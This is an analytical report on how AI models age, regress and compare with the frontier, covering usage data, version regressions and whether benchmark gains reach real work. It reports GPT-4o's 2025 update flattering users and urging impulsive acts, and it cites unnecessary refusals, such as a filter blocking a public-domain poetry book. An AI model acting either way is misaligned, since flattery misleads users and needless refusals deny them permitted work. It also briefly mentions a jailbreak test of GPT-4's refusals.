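Tunguz matched OpenRouter's weekly list of most-used models with their Artificial Analysis scores for 30 weeks, from November 2025 to the end of May 2026, so the share predates Fable 5. He left out models outside the named top group. A model counted as near the state of the art if it scored within 10% of the best one on that week's list. If the best scored 56, a model with 50 fell short. By his count, the index makes a large jump of three to five points about once a quarter, so a model could fall into the 84% below the cutoff within a few months of leading. The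 share near the top fell only slightly, from 17.5% in the first thirteen weeks to 14.6% in the last thirteen.

The data also leave out everyone who uses OpenAI's, Anthropic's or Google's own services, as Tunguz acknowledges in a footnote. This omission probably matters more than the 10% rule, because a company that always wants the newest Claude can buy it from Anthropic, while OpenRouter is more useful to developers who compare many models, often on price. Token counts also don't measure how many people use a model, since one program that sorts millions of documents overnight can generate more tokens than thousands of people asking questions.

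Mozilla counted eight open-weight models among OpenRouter's ten most-used in August 2026. But closed providers received 96% of what customers spent on models there between May and September 2025, according to Linux Foundation figures that Tom's Hardware cites. The likely explanation is that customers send bulk work to cheap models and pay much more per token for the rest, though the two figures cover different periods and can't be combined exactly.

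Tunguz also compares prices. In one week in August, six models generated about 80% of the tokens from OpenRouter's named models. They averaged 77% of the best Artificial Analysis score and cost $0.50 per million tokens, which is 2.5% of the $20 he gives for Fable 5. He also cites figures from the payments company Ramp that put Fable 5 at about $10, which would make it 5%. A model with 77% of the best score may do one job just as well as the best model and fail completely at another, so the percentage doesn't measure how useful it is by comparison.

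Ramp's data, which include purchases made directly from the developers, also show a preference for cheaper models. A month after its launch, Fable 5 accounted for 6% of the Anthropic tokens that Ramp tracked and 11% of the spending. The June suspension may explain part of this low share. GPT-5.6 Sol, the most expensive of the main versions, accounted for about a quarter of the OpenAI tokens.

### When an older or cheaper model is the right choice

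Suppose a cheap model does a job for 5 cents and succeeds 95% of the time, while the best model costs $2 and succeeds 98% of the time. The best model costs an extra $1.95 per job and prevents three failures in every hundred jobs, so it pays off only if a failure costs more than $1.95/0.03, or $65. It isn't worth using to sort customer emails, where a mistake wastes a minute of someone's time, but it could easily be worth using to check the security of a payment system. On a harder job, where the success rates are 40% and 70%, the best model pays off at the same prices when a failure costs more than $6.50.

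Buyers seem to choose models roughly by task. Tunguz names software architecture and security design as work where the best model is worth its price. Krikorian told Ars Technica that whether to pay for closed models depends on the workload, not on the organisation. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI models, describes a trade-off between the value of the most intelligent model and the enormous savings available once an open model can do a given task. The best closed models then make new tasks possible, and open models have to catch up again.

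A lagging model can also be good enough to do harm. According to Epoch AI, GLM-5.3 turned security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet shipped to users into working attacks on six releases, for about $1,000 each. It was six to seven months behind the frontier at the time.

Stability is another reason not to use the newest model. Developers put dates in the names of many versions they sell through their programming interfaces, such as gpt-4o-2024-11-20. A company can pin such a version, so that its software keeps using it after a new one comes out. The company then knows that its instructions, tests and approvals still apply. It may lose little performance at first. Epoch AI lists three versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash from April, June and September 2025, which scored 140.7, 140.4 and 143.4. A company that pinned the April version would have missed nothing in June and less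 than three points in September. But a company that pins a leading model for a year ends up 14 points behind if the frontier gains 14 points in that time.

Pinning a closed model works only until the developer retires the version. When METR revised its time horizons, it couldn't retest some older models because they were no longer available. A company whose pinned version is retired has to switch to another and repeat its own checks, and its users may have liked the old one better. A developer can't retire weights that a buyer has downloaded, and for some buyers that is worth a few months' lag.

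Other people use a weaker model without choosing to, as many ChatGPT users did when OpenAI's software set GPT-5's effort level for them. A commenter on *tdko's Shortform* believed that this routing applied only in ChatGPT, not in the developer API. The ECI can't show the loss, because Epoch AI gives GPT-5 the same score of 150 at high effort, medium effort and in its chat version. Paying for the best model doesn't always prevent this, because Fable 5's safeguards passed some requests to the older Opus 4.8.

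### Research on models that have already been replaced

Even studies written quickly are often out of date when they appear. Mozilla published its report on September 15 with data up to September 1. In those two weeks OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and Artificial Analysis then changed the tests in the index that Mozilla used. Tunguz's data on OpenRouter shares were eleven weeks old when he published them. METR (2026) published its review of part of Anthropic's February risk report on May 8, about a month after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

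Clinical research is much slower, since it can require ethical approval, participant recruitment and peer review. If a team picks the best available model for a trial with doctors and publishes the results 18 months later, the frontier will have moved 21 ECI points at 14 points a year. That is slightly more than the distance between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. At a rate of one every 53 days or so, about ten new records will have been set in that time. The delay is even longer if the team starts with a model that is no longer new.

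How much this gap matters depends on what a study concluded. Findings that a model failed at a task go out of date fastest. On Epoch AI's test of reasoning about photos of IKEA furniture assembly, the best score rose from 28% to 80% in ten months, so a paper on how badly AI reads such photos could have been wrong about the newest models before it finished peer review. Rankings of named models and measured error rates also go out of date quickly. Findings that a model succeeded last longer, because if a 2024 model could do a task reliably, the best model today almost certainly can, provided that the test was sound and the model had not memorised the answers.

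Findings about people and methods can stay valid after the models have been replaced. When METR questioned Anthropic's survey of its own staff in May 2026, it relied on its earlier finding that people are poor judges of how much AI speeds up their work, although the models had changed completely since then. METR also found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one, which is an error whatever model the staff were using. The FrontierMath scores that Fortune reported in January 2025 are long out of date, but Fortune also reported that OpenAI had funded the benchmark, which it was using to promote o3. That is still a good reason to ask who paid for a test.

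It is harder to tell whether newer models have made studies of how people and AI work together outdated. If doctors ignore a model's advice even when it is correct, a better model won't help them much, and the finding may hold for years. But if they ignored it because the old model was often wrong, they may learn to trust the new one, and only a new trial can show whether they do.

An old study can also be useful to readers who still use the version it tested. For a hospital that approved and pinned that version in 2025, a trial of the newest release would be less relevant. The study may mislead readers who apply it to a product that has since changed. They can check for such changes if the paper gives the exact version, effort setting and harness, but not if it says only "ChatGPT".

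## Can a newer version be worse?

The June suspension of Fable 5 refuted claim (b), that the product a person uses will not get worse, but a government ordered it, so it is weak evidence about ordinary updates. An update can lower a model's ability, or change its behavior without affecting its ability. A developer can also run an unchanged model badly, ration it or charge more for it. A benchmark may reveal lost ability, but it will usually miss a colder tone or a tighter usage limit.

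### Newer versions with lower scores

In Epoch AI's September table, several versions score lower than the ones they followed. Three examples, with 90% intervals in brackets:

| Older version | ECI | Newer version | ECI | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 126.2 (120.8–130.1) | GPT-4, June 2023 | 121.9 (116.0–124.2) | 4.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, March 2025 | 144.6 (142.6–147.3) | Gemini 2.5 Pro, May 2025 | 143.0 (139.6–145.8) | 1.6 |
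| Grok 4.20, February 2026 | 152.1 (149.3–154.1) | Grok 4.3 Beta, April 2026 | 149.2 (147.8–150.6) | 2.9 |

The intervals overlap in all three rows, so none of these declines is certain, but overlap doesn't rule out a decline. If the errors in the two scores are independent, the 90% interval for the difference extends about 6.2 points each way for GPT-4, 3.9 for Gemini and 2.8 for Grok. Only Grok's drop is larger than its margin, and the excess is slight. Anyone who searches a table this long for declines will also find a few that are due to chance.

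Google and xAI soon regained the points they had lost. Google's next version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, in June 2025, scored 145.8, and xAI's Grok 4.5 scored 153.9 twelve weeks after the beta. OpenAI took longer, as its first model to score above the March 2023 version of GPT-4 was a version of GPT-4 Turbo in April 2024, ten months after the June 2023 release.

### The dispute over GPT-4 in 2023

By the summer of 2023, many users were convinced that GPT-4 had deteriorated. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, gave the March and June versions the same tasks. These are some of the results in the revised paper:

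| Test | March | June |
|---|---|---|
| Telling prime numbers from composite ones | 84.0% | 51.1% |
| Code that passes as submitted | 52% | 10% |
| The same code after removing extra text | 52% | 70% |
| Questions answered by searching Wikipedia | 1.2% | 37.8% |
| US medical licensing exam | 86.6% | 82.4% |

GPT-4's apparent sharp decline in coding came from the way its answers were formatted. The researchers gave the model 50 easy programming problems, asked for only the code, and sent its responses to an automatic judge. The June version added the marks that chat windows use to display text as code, and the judge rejected correct solutions because it couldn't run programs containing those marks. When the researchers removed everything that wasn't code, the June version scored 18 points higher than the earlier version, rather than 42 points lower.

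Formatting also affected the Wikipedia test, but there it counted against the March version. In the paper's example, that version found the right answer but wrote it in a form the surrounding software couldn't read, so its score of 1.2% partly reflected formatting.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor replied to the paper's first version in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, published in AI as Normal Technology. They distinguished capability (what a model can do) from behaviour (what it does with a particular prompt). An update changes only the post-training, so they expected it to alter behaviour but leave capabilities largely the same. They found no evidence in the paper that capabilities had declined.

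They also pointed out that the first version of the paper hadn't checked whether the code was correct, and that every number in its maths test was prime, so a model that always answered "prime" would have scored 100%. They then tested 500 composite numbers and found that the March version of the model nearly always guessed "prime" and the June version nearly always guessed "composite".

The revised paper corrected both faults. The June version wrote more correct programs than the March version, which supports Narayanan and Kapoor, but the maths results support them less. On a test of 500 primes and 500 composites, the March version scored 84%, whereas a model that always gives the same answer would score 50%. The two teams' findings probably differ because Narayanan and Kapoor left out composites with small factors, while Chen and colleagues included easy ones, such as even numbers.

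Most of the fall in the maths score came from a change in how GPT-4 responded to an instruction to think step by step. The March version wrote 638 characters on average, but the June version wrote about four, just enough for a yes or no. Without that instruction, the two versions scored 59.6% and 51.0%, so the gap shrank from 33 points to 9. That fits a change in behaviour better than a loss of ability. Showing that the ability had fully survived would require a prompt that brought the June version back to 84%.

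The difference between capability and behaviour matters for claim (a), which is about the best available ability, but hardly matters for claim (b). Narayanan and Kapoor concede that frustrated users will find little comfort in hearing that the ability still exists but needs a new prompt, and that software built on a model can break when the model's behaviour changes.

A small drop in an average score can also hide many newly wrong answers. On the medical exam the score fell by only 4.2 points, but 12.2% of the answers changed. As many as 8% of the questions could have gone from right to wrong while 4% went from wrong to right. James Zou, one of the paper's authors, said in Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* that it was very difficult to tell whether GPT-4 was getting better or worse overall.

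### Too flattering, then too cold

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. In the release note, OpenAI promised better use of memory and stronger problem-solving in science and maths. But the updated model also flattered users, and OpenAI admits in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

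Before the launch, OpenAI's tests had mostly looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and trusted the users' reactions over the experts' unease. User approval is a poor way to detect flattery because people often like being flattered.

Less than four months later, OpenAI faced the opposite complaint. Willison noted that when a ChatGPT account received GPT-5 in August 2025, it lost the older models with no transition period. GPT-5 scores about 20 points higher than GPT-4o on the ECI, but many people wanted GPT-4o back. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes a Reddit post with 10,000 upvotes in which a user credited GPT-4o with helping them through anxiety and depression.

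Some complaints were about GPT-5's ability. Altman admitted that the software choosing a model for each request wasn't working as intended and had made GPT-5 seem less intelligent, according to Storyboard18's *'We hear you'*. Within days, OpenAI restored GPT-4o to paying customers, but not to free users, and promised plenty of notice before any future removal.

On January 29, 2026, OpenAI (2026) gave 15 days' notice that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on February 13. It said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day and that newer versions had more adjustable personalities. That share understates GPT-4o's popularity because free users couldn't choose it, and even 0.1% of 500 million is half a million people. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported another backlash, partly over the new model's comparatively cold personality.

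So the model that users fought to keep was one that OpenAI had recently had to make less agreeable. Whether a change of manner counts as a decline depends on the user, even when the newer model scores higher on ability. In November 2026, after the release of GPT-6.2 Astra, Altman conceded in a post quoted by Zvi that OpenAI still had more to do to make its models "nice to work with".

### The same model, run badly

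A model's answers can also get worse when nobody has changed the model. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three bugs in the systems that ran Claude in August and early September 2025. One bug at first sent 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for much longer texts. A routine change in how Anthropic spread the load then raised the share to 16% in the worst hour, on August 31. About 30% of people using Claude Code, the company's coding agent, had at least one message go to the wrong servers. Users sent to a wrong server were likely to stay there, so some got very poor answers while others noticed nothing.

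Another bug occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. The third sometimes made the software discard the most probable next token. Anthropic's usual evaluations missed the damage, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake.

In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each reported changes that made one of their products worse without introducing a new model. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes the Claude Code cases, and OpenAI's release notes describe the ChatGPT case.

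| Product | What went wrong | Start | Fix | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Requests went to the wrong servers | Aug 5, 2025 | Sep 4, 2025 | 30 |
| GPT-5.2 in ChatGPT | OpenAI cut the Extended thinking time by mistake | Jan 10, 2026 | Feb 4, 2026 | 25 |
| Claude Code | Anthropic lowered the default effort from high to medium | Mar 4, 2026 | Apr 7, 2026 | 34 |
| Claude Code | A bug kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning | Mar 26, 2026 | Apr 10, 2026 | 15 |
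| Claude Code | An instruction to write less hurt coding quality | Apr 16, 2026 | Apr 20, 2026 | 4 |

All of these declines lasted less than five weeks, except on a few platforms where Anthropic's 2025 fix arrived later. But they can follow one another closely. At least one of the three Claude Code problems was present on 41 of the 47 days from March 4 to April 20. Customers who used the same models through Anthropic's programming interface had none of these problems. The list is biased towards short declines because it includes only problems that a company found, fixed and made public.

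### Can users tell when a model gets worse?

In both of Anthropic's cases, users complained before the company's tests showed a problem. That is a good reason to take complaints seriously, but people also report declines that haven't happened. *ChatGPT kiedyś odpowiadał lepiej?*, a report in the Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita, describes a study by Zihan Chen, Di Zhu and Lei Nico Zheng of 1.2 million votes on Chatbot Arena (now LMArena). For the same pairs of unchanged models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, or about 21 points a year.

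The rise persisted when the researchers accounted for the language and difficulty of the requests. First-time voters were also 11.6 points more critical than first-time voters a year earlier. The most likely explanation is that better models had raised everyone's expectations. Overall dissatisfaction rose only slightly, from 19.4% to 20.6%, because the models on the site improved about as fast as people's standards rose.

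User polls are weak evidence of decline. Centrum.cz's *Google má problém*, a Czech report from late 2026, describes a poll by the magazine Android Authority in which over 60% of more than 1,200 voters said Gemini had got worse in recent months. The voters chose to take part, and unhappy users have more reason to. Gemini may have got worse, but a poll like this could give the same result even if Google had changed nothing.

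### Filters, limits and prices

According to the same report, paying Gemini users can get worse answers even when nothing is broken, because Google lets them continue with a lighter model, Flash-Lite, after they reach certain limits. OpenAI says ChatGPT has worked similarly since March 2026, when it began moving paying customers who used up their allowance of GPT-5.4 Thinking to the smaller GPT-5.4 mini. A customer who uses either service more than usual one week may therefore see a decline that a lighter user never sees.

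*‘Gotten Lazy’* (2026), from the AI complaints blog The AI Downside, quotes a paying ChatGPT user who hit the five-hour usage limit on Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, in less than an hour. OpenAI had reintroduced that limit, and the user's allowance was running out much faster than it had a few weeks before. One person's post can't show how common this was, but a tighter limit raises the price of each task even if the subscription costs the same.

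Filters can also block tasks that the model can still do. In The AI Downside's *'Responsible AI at Work'* (2026), users describe Claude refusing to transcribe a handwritten punk lyric sheet and blocking a book of poems. A commenter said a copyright filter had blocked the book, which had entered the US public domain on January 1, 2026. If so, the filter was correct until that date and then became wrong because nobody updated it. These anecdotes don't show that newer versions refuse more than older ones. OpenAI acknowledged "unnecessary refusals" in ChatGPT when it retired GPT-4o, but it didn't say how often they occurred.

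### Why improving one quality can cost another

In the GPT-4 study, Chen and colleagues measured refusals in successive versions. They asked 100 questions that a model isn't supposed to answer directly, then repeated them inside a well-known "jailbreak", a story meant to trick the model into ignoring its rules. They also asked 1,506 questions from public opinion polls.

| GPT-4 gave a direct answer to | March 2023 | June 2023 |
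|---|---|---|
| Sensitive questions | 21% | 5% |
| Sensitive questions inside a jailbreak | 78% | 31% |
| Opinion-poll questions | 97.6% | 22.1% |

The June version was much harder to misuse, but it was also much less useful to anyone studying the opinions that models express. When asked whether the US would become less important in the world, it replied that as an AI it had no personal opinions, which some people would call an improvement. The study doesn't prove that the safety training caused the change, since OpenAI may have trained the model separately to avoid opinions.

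Anthropic's instruction to write less is a cleaner test of cause and effect. Anthropic told Claude Code to keep final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more, and text between steps to 25. Weeks of internal testing had found no harm. After users complained, Anthropic removed lines from the instructions one at a time and ran a broader set of tests. On one of them, both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 scored about 3% lower with the limit. The models write out part of their work as they go, so a word limit can also reduce how much they think.

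Training produces trade-offs like these because it rewards several qualities at once. OpenAI explains that its models learn from a weighted mix of signals, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. Suppose there are only two signals, a main one and users' thumbs-up ratings, and that the ratings have weight w:

reward = (1 − w) × main signal + w × user rating

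An honest answer might score 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 with users, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the users' score has a weight, w, of 0.1 in the total, the honest answer gets 0.77 and the flattering one 0.63, so training favours honesty. If w is 0.5, they get 0.65 and 0.75, so training favours flattery. The flattering answer scores higher once w passes one third, even though nobody has decided that honesty matters less.

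OpenAI believes something like this happened in April 2025. It had added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and this and other changes together weakened the main signal that had kept flattery in check. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. A developer can avoid such side effects only for the qualities it measures, and OpenAI wasn't yet measuring flattery in its launch tests.

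### When can the best option not get worse?

A new release can't leave a customer worse off if the old version stays available, works as before and keeps the same price, and switching back is free, because the customer can use whichever version is better for them. If switching back isn't free, a customer can be worse off by up to the cost of switching before it makes sense to return.

ChatGPT subscribers lost GPT-4o in February 2026, but OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* notes that developers could still use it through the programming interface. Companies whose own software used the model that way could carry on as before. Subscribers who wanted to keep using it would have had to find or build another chat program and pay by the token.

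A new default can make a product worse for most of its users even when they can easily reverse it. When Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default effort to medium, anyone could raise it again with one command. The company added notices and an effort selector to make this clearer, but most users stayed on medium and so had a worse product than before.

Open weights guarantee only that the old version stays available. If a customer runs a copy on their own machines, nobody else can retrain it or add a filter to it. Anyone who downloaded Kimi K3 in July 2026 can keep a model that scores 157.3 on Epoch AI's index, slightly above GPT-5.4, which OpenAI released that March. The drawback is a lower starting point, since Fable 5 already scored about five points higher.

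When another company runs a model, its price and quality can change even if the weights stay the same. The AI Downside reports that in August 2026, Reddit users complained that DeepSeek's open models had become worse through some hosting companies and four times as expensive from DeepSeek itself. A customer can change hosts, but then has to check that the new one runs the model properly.

People who run the model themselves need working software as well as the weights. Claude's weights did not change during Anthropic's 2025 bugs, and the faults were in the software that routed requests and picked each token. A hospital that wants the same answers next year therefore has to keep the software and settings fixed too, and retest the whole system whenever it replaces the hardware.

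## Do gains on tests carry over to real work?

A company that switches versions has to test and approve its system again, so a newer model is worth switching to only if it does the company's own work noticeably better. Benchmark scores are indirect evidence of such an improvement (claim (d)). Most benchmarks, as Lee notes, use self-contained tasks with easily verified results. At work, people often don't know at first what needs doing, and they may disagree afterwards about whether it went well.

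Since September 2026, OpenAI and Google have published figures on how often AI agents succeed at tasks the companies' own staff give them. These figures cover only AI developers, but they are much closer to ordinary use than benchmarks are.

### What OpenAI's agents finish without help

In October, OpenAI's agents completed an estimated 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*. On tasks of four to eight hours, their success rate rose from 13% to 35%.

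Both the success and the length of a task are estimates. OpenAI's first report, in September, says that an AI agent classified records of the researchers' work by looking for evidence of how each task had ended, and that OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. A task's length is an estimate of the time a person would have needed, whereas METR has timed people on most of its tasks. OpenAI updated its method for the November report, so the success rates in the two reports aren't directly comparable.

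Counting only unaided work is a strict standard, because it excludes tasks in which a researcher corrects an agent once and still saves most of a day. In the six months before the September report, a person had to step in at least once in over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours.

The success rate also varies widely with the kind of work. The second and fourth rows come from a Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), and the others from OpenAI's own summary:

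| Task | Unaided success |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments to train and test models | 29% |
| Writing code that serves models to users | 25% |

TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives figures for broader categories of work between August and October: 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure.

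With differences this large, the average success rate can rise without the agents improving. Suppose agents always succeed at 79% of monitoring tasks and 25% of serving code tasks, and researchers give them nothing else. If monitoring grows from 20% of the tasks to 60%, the average rises from 36% to 57%. Something like this may have happened at OpenAI, where the use of agents for technical help and monitoring grew especially fast between January and August. But researchers also began delegating more ambitious work, which would pull the average down. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that changes in what researchers delegate may explain part of the rise.

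Researchers at OpenAI do behave as if agents had become more useful. Several teams used to hold office hours for colleagues whose experiments had broken. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding them. In an internal poll, 27 of 28 researchers said they would rather work with the newest internal model than with a mid-career engineer and a model from 2024. The poll bears directly on (d) because it compares an old model with a new one, but the choice was hypothetical and the respondents' employer sells the new model. The median researcher also uses agents worth $2,400 a day at list prices, but this is weaker evidence because researchers don't pay for them themselves.

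The gains have barely reached some parts of the job. High-level planning made up very little of what the agents wrote, and OpenAI's researchers credited people with all the central ideas behind GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, some described working out ideas with Codex. TechRadar adds that seemingly finished work can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct.

Google also distinguishes between parts of the job and the whole. Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon explained* lists Google's own examples of what the model has done, such as finding savings that freed more than 300 tebibytes of memory in its data centres and helping to move projects of over 800,000 lines of code to another programming language. Yet Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) finds no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development, although the company is automating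 some parts of it.

### Nine minutes at Google, sixteen at OpenAI

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, published in November 2026, the technologist Ramez Naam used these records to criticize the best-known charts of AI progress. He writes that the agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Google's figure comes from a chart released with Gemini 4 Argon and covers a single period.

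Naam then used benchmark scores to predict task lengths. Among the models METR has measured, the 80% time horizon doubles with each rise of about five ECI points, so an ECI score can be converted into an expected task length. That length was roughly nine hours for OpenAI, 33 times the real figure, and roughly six hours for Google, 41 times the real figure. He also argues that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's 80% figure rose much more slowly from June to October than it would have on METR's trend. He therefore disputes both the level of the charts and their growth rate, but the evidence for the two claims is not equally good.

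Part of the gap in level comes from whose time the charts measure. METR's contractors are new to each project, and Naam acknowledges that a specialist may be up to ten times faster. If OpenAI's estimates describe a researcher who knows the code, a nine-hour task on METR's scale could be a one-hour task on OpenAI's. The full tenfold correction would shrink the gaps from factors of 33 and 41 to about three and four. If the estimates describe an ordinary skilled programmer, the gaps stay as large as Naam says.

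Impossible requests also shorten measured horizons, the 80% horizon far more than the 50% one. Suppose 15% of researchers' requests can't succeed because the request is too vague or a tool is broken. An agent must then succeed at 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall. With the slope of METR's curve for GPT-5, the model's 80% horizon would look 5.5 times shorter than on a benchmark with no impossible tasks, while its 50% horizon would look only about 1.5 times shorter. Naam raised OpenAI's figure to allow for this, so the 16 minutes already include an adjustment. But nobody knows how many of the requests were impossible, and a few percentage points would change the 80% horizon a lot.

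An agent can sometimes resolve a vague request by asking what the user meant, but current models are poor at this. A team from Tencent and Tsinghua University tested eleven models from 2026 on search tasks with ambiguous or false details, and let them ask a simulated user for clarification. With no warning about the ambiguity, the best model got 43.1% right and Claude Opus 4.7 got 39.8%, according to The Decoder's *AI search agents don't fail at searching*. Searching repeatedly often worked worse than guessing.

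Tests of long tasks mostly avoid this difficulty by giving complete instructions. In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and Denton (2026) removed pieces of information from such tasks one at a time and ran agents to see which omissions spoiled the result. They found that leading models differed greatly in how well they recovered by asking questions. Running the same method on assignments like OpenAI's could show how much of Naam's gap comes from vague requests. An agent may even lose credit in a measure of unaided work for asking a question its user would welcome.

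The selection of tasks could make the gap look larger or smaller than it is. Researchers may do the quick, easy jobs themselves and delegate the annoying ones, which would make agents look worse than they are. They may also have learned what agents are good at and stopped delegating the rest, which would make agents look better. OpenAI's exclusion of uncertain outcomes removes some of the work that is hardest to judge. Outsiders can't measure these effects, and doing so would require a random sample of all the researchers' work, delegated or not.

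### Has real work improved more slowly than the benchmarks?

OpenAI's own success rates cast doubt on Naam's claim about growth. In October, its agents succeeded at 35% of the four-to-eight-hour tasks, compared with 23% of tasks half as long in March. At that modest success rate, the length of task they could handle more than doubled in seven months.

METR's kind of curve can turn the four published rates into horizons, if we treat the two groups as tasks of about 2.8 and 5.7 hours:

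| Success rate | Task length in March | Task length in October | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 2.6-fold |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3-fold |

At METR's doubling time of 131 days, growth over the same months would be about threefold. So at 50% success, OpenAI's agents improved at real work almost as fast as models have improved on METR's tasks. At 80% they hardly improved at all, which is Naam's point. OpenAI's models were still improving on benchmarks despite the slow growth at 80%. The company's internal version of the ECI has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, slightly faster than Epoch AI's 14 points a year for the public frontier.

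Both results would make sense if some requests fail whatever the model does, because of bad instructions or broken tools. As models improve, the success rate would rise quickly on long tasks, but on short tasks it would already be near the limit set by these failures. The 80% horizon would then stay short until people write better requests or agents learn to ask about bad ones.

The 80% figures, however, are sensitive to small changes in the data, because they extend the curve far below two hours, where the data begin. If the October rate on the longer tasks had been 32% instead of 35%, the 80% horizon would be 28 minutes instead of 16, while the 50% horizon would change by only a few minutes. The table's 16 minutes match Naam's figure partly by luck, since he made an adjustment that this calculation omits.

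The gap in level between tests and real work is also smaller at 50% success. METR put Mythos Preview's 50% horizon at 16 hours or more in the spring, at least seven times the October figure in the table. A difference of that size could come entirely from experts being faster than METR's contractors. Naam is right, as METR also warns, that a benchmark horizon isn't the length of job that can be handed to an AI and left unchecked. His claim that real work is falling further behind tests is much weaker, because it depends on the 80% threshold, a few months of data and a changing mix of tasks.

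Hanania is sympathetic to the argument. In *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think*, he uses Naam's main chart to answer a critic who had cited METR's horizons and the ECI as evidence that powerful AI is near. The obvious counterexample is Anthropic, where METR found in a November investigation that models were improving about twice as fast as before. According to The Indian Express, METR also saw no significant bottleneck that would stop further gains there. But Naam complains that Anthropic hasn't published task records like OpenAI's, so outsiders can't compare its agents' success at real assignments with their benchmark scores.

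### What happened when programmers tried it

Records of successful tasks don't show how long the work would have taken without AI, but an experiment can. In the best-known one, in early 2025, METR had 16 experienced open-source developers do 246 real tasks in projects they knew well, and randomly chose the tasks on which they could use AI. With AI, mostly Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet in the code editor Cursor, the developers took 19% longer. They had expected AI to make them 24% faster, and afterwards they still believed it had made them about 20% faster.

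This finding is dated, because those models are nearly two years old and the agents programmers use today work quite differently. It still shows how much a model's benchmark performance can differ from its usefulness at work. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded half the time on METR's own tasks that take a person about an hour, yet it didn't save time for people who already knew their code.

METR began a larger trial in August 2025 and reported on it in February 2026. Developers who returned from the first trial now took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and newly recruited ones took 4% less. Both confidence intervals include zero, ranging from 38% less time to 9% more for returning developers and from 15% less to 9% more for new ones. METR considered these estimates unreliable and decided to redesign the experiment.

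Many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, which made its benefit harder to measure. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. AI probably helped most on those tasks, so the measured benefit was probably too small. Tasks also became harder to time once people ran several agents at once and did other things while they waited. In July, METR (2026) still described accurate experiments of this kind as very difficult to run. The developers' reluctance is some evidence that the tools had improved, but the first trial gives reason not to take people's own estimates of the benefit at face value.

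In another METR study, from March 2026, four maintainers, the people who decide which changes a software project accepts, reviewed the quality of AI-written solutions to problems from SWE-bench Verified. They would have rejected about half of the solutions that passed the benchmark's automatic tests. METR adjusted that figure for the maintainers' strictness, since they also rejected about a third of the human-written changes that their projects had accepted.

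The solutions came from models released between mid-2024 and late 2025. Over that period the maintainers' acceptance rate rose along with the test scores, so at least some of the benchmark gains carried over. The acceptance rate seemed to rise somewhat more slowly than the scores, but the study was too small to establish the difference. Many of the rejected solutions could have been fixed after a round of comments, which human contributors get but the models did not. Benchmarks such as FrontierCode now include the maintainer's standard in the score.

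### Freelance jobs, scored as a client would

Outside software, the Remote Labor Index is the most direct comparison of successive versions of AI models. The Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI built it in 2025 from 240 projects that freelancers had completed for pay, in fields such as product design, animation, architecture and data analysis. A typical project had taken the freelancer about 11 hours. The model gets the client's brief and files, and people judge whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least equal to the freelancer's.

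When the index appeared in October 2025, the best AI agent completed 2.5% of the projects. Opus 5.5 later reached 21.3%, and Fable 5.2 reached 41.3% in November 2026. The projects were jobs that someone had paid for, so these gains weaken the idea that models improve only on artificial tests.

These projects are still tidier than much other work. Each has a complete brief and a finished result to compare against, the client doesn't change their mind halfway, and the index excludes jobs that require teamwork or talking to the client. The latest scores also come from Anthropic's launch table. But the test was hard for the models of 2025 because the whole product had to be usable. A logo with one misspelled word or a floor plan with one missing door would fail.

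### Why usefulness can arrive late and then suddenly

When a job succeeds only if every step is right, steady improvement looks sudden. On a job of ten independent steps, like the one in the earlier example, most of the benefit comes from the last few points of reliability per step, long after scores on a test of single steps start to look close to the maximum.

Checking makes the effect stronger. Suppose a person needs 40% as long to instruct the model and check its work as to do the job themselves, and has to redo the job from scratch if the model has failed. The time they need, compared with working alone, is then

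0.4 + (1 − p¹⁰),

where p is the model's success rate per step.

| Success per step | Whole job correct | Time needed, compared with working alone |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 3% | 137% |
| 80% | 11% | 129% |
| 90% | 35% | 105% |
| 95% | 60% | 80% |
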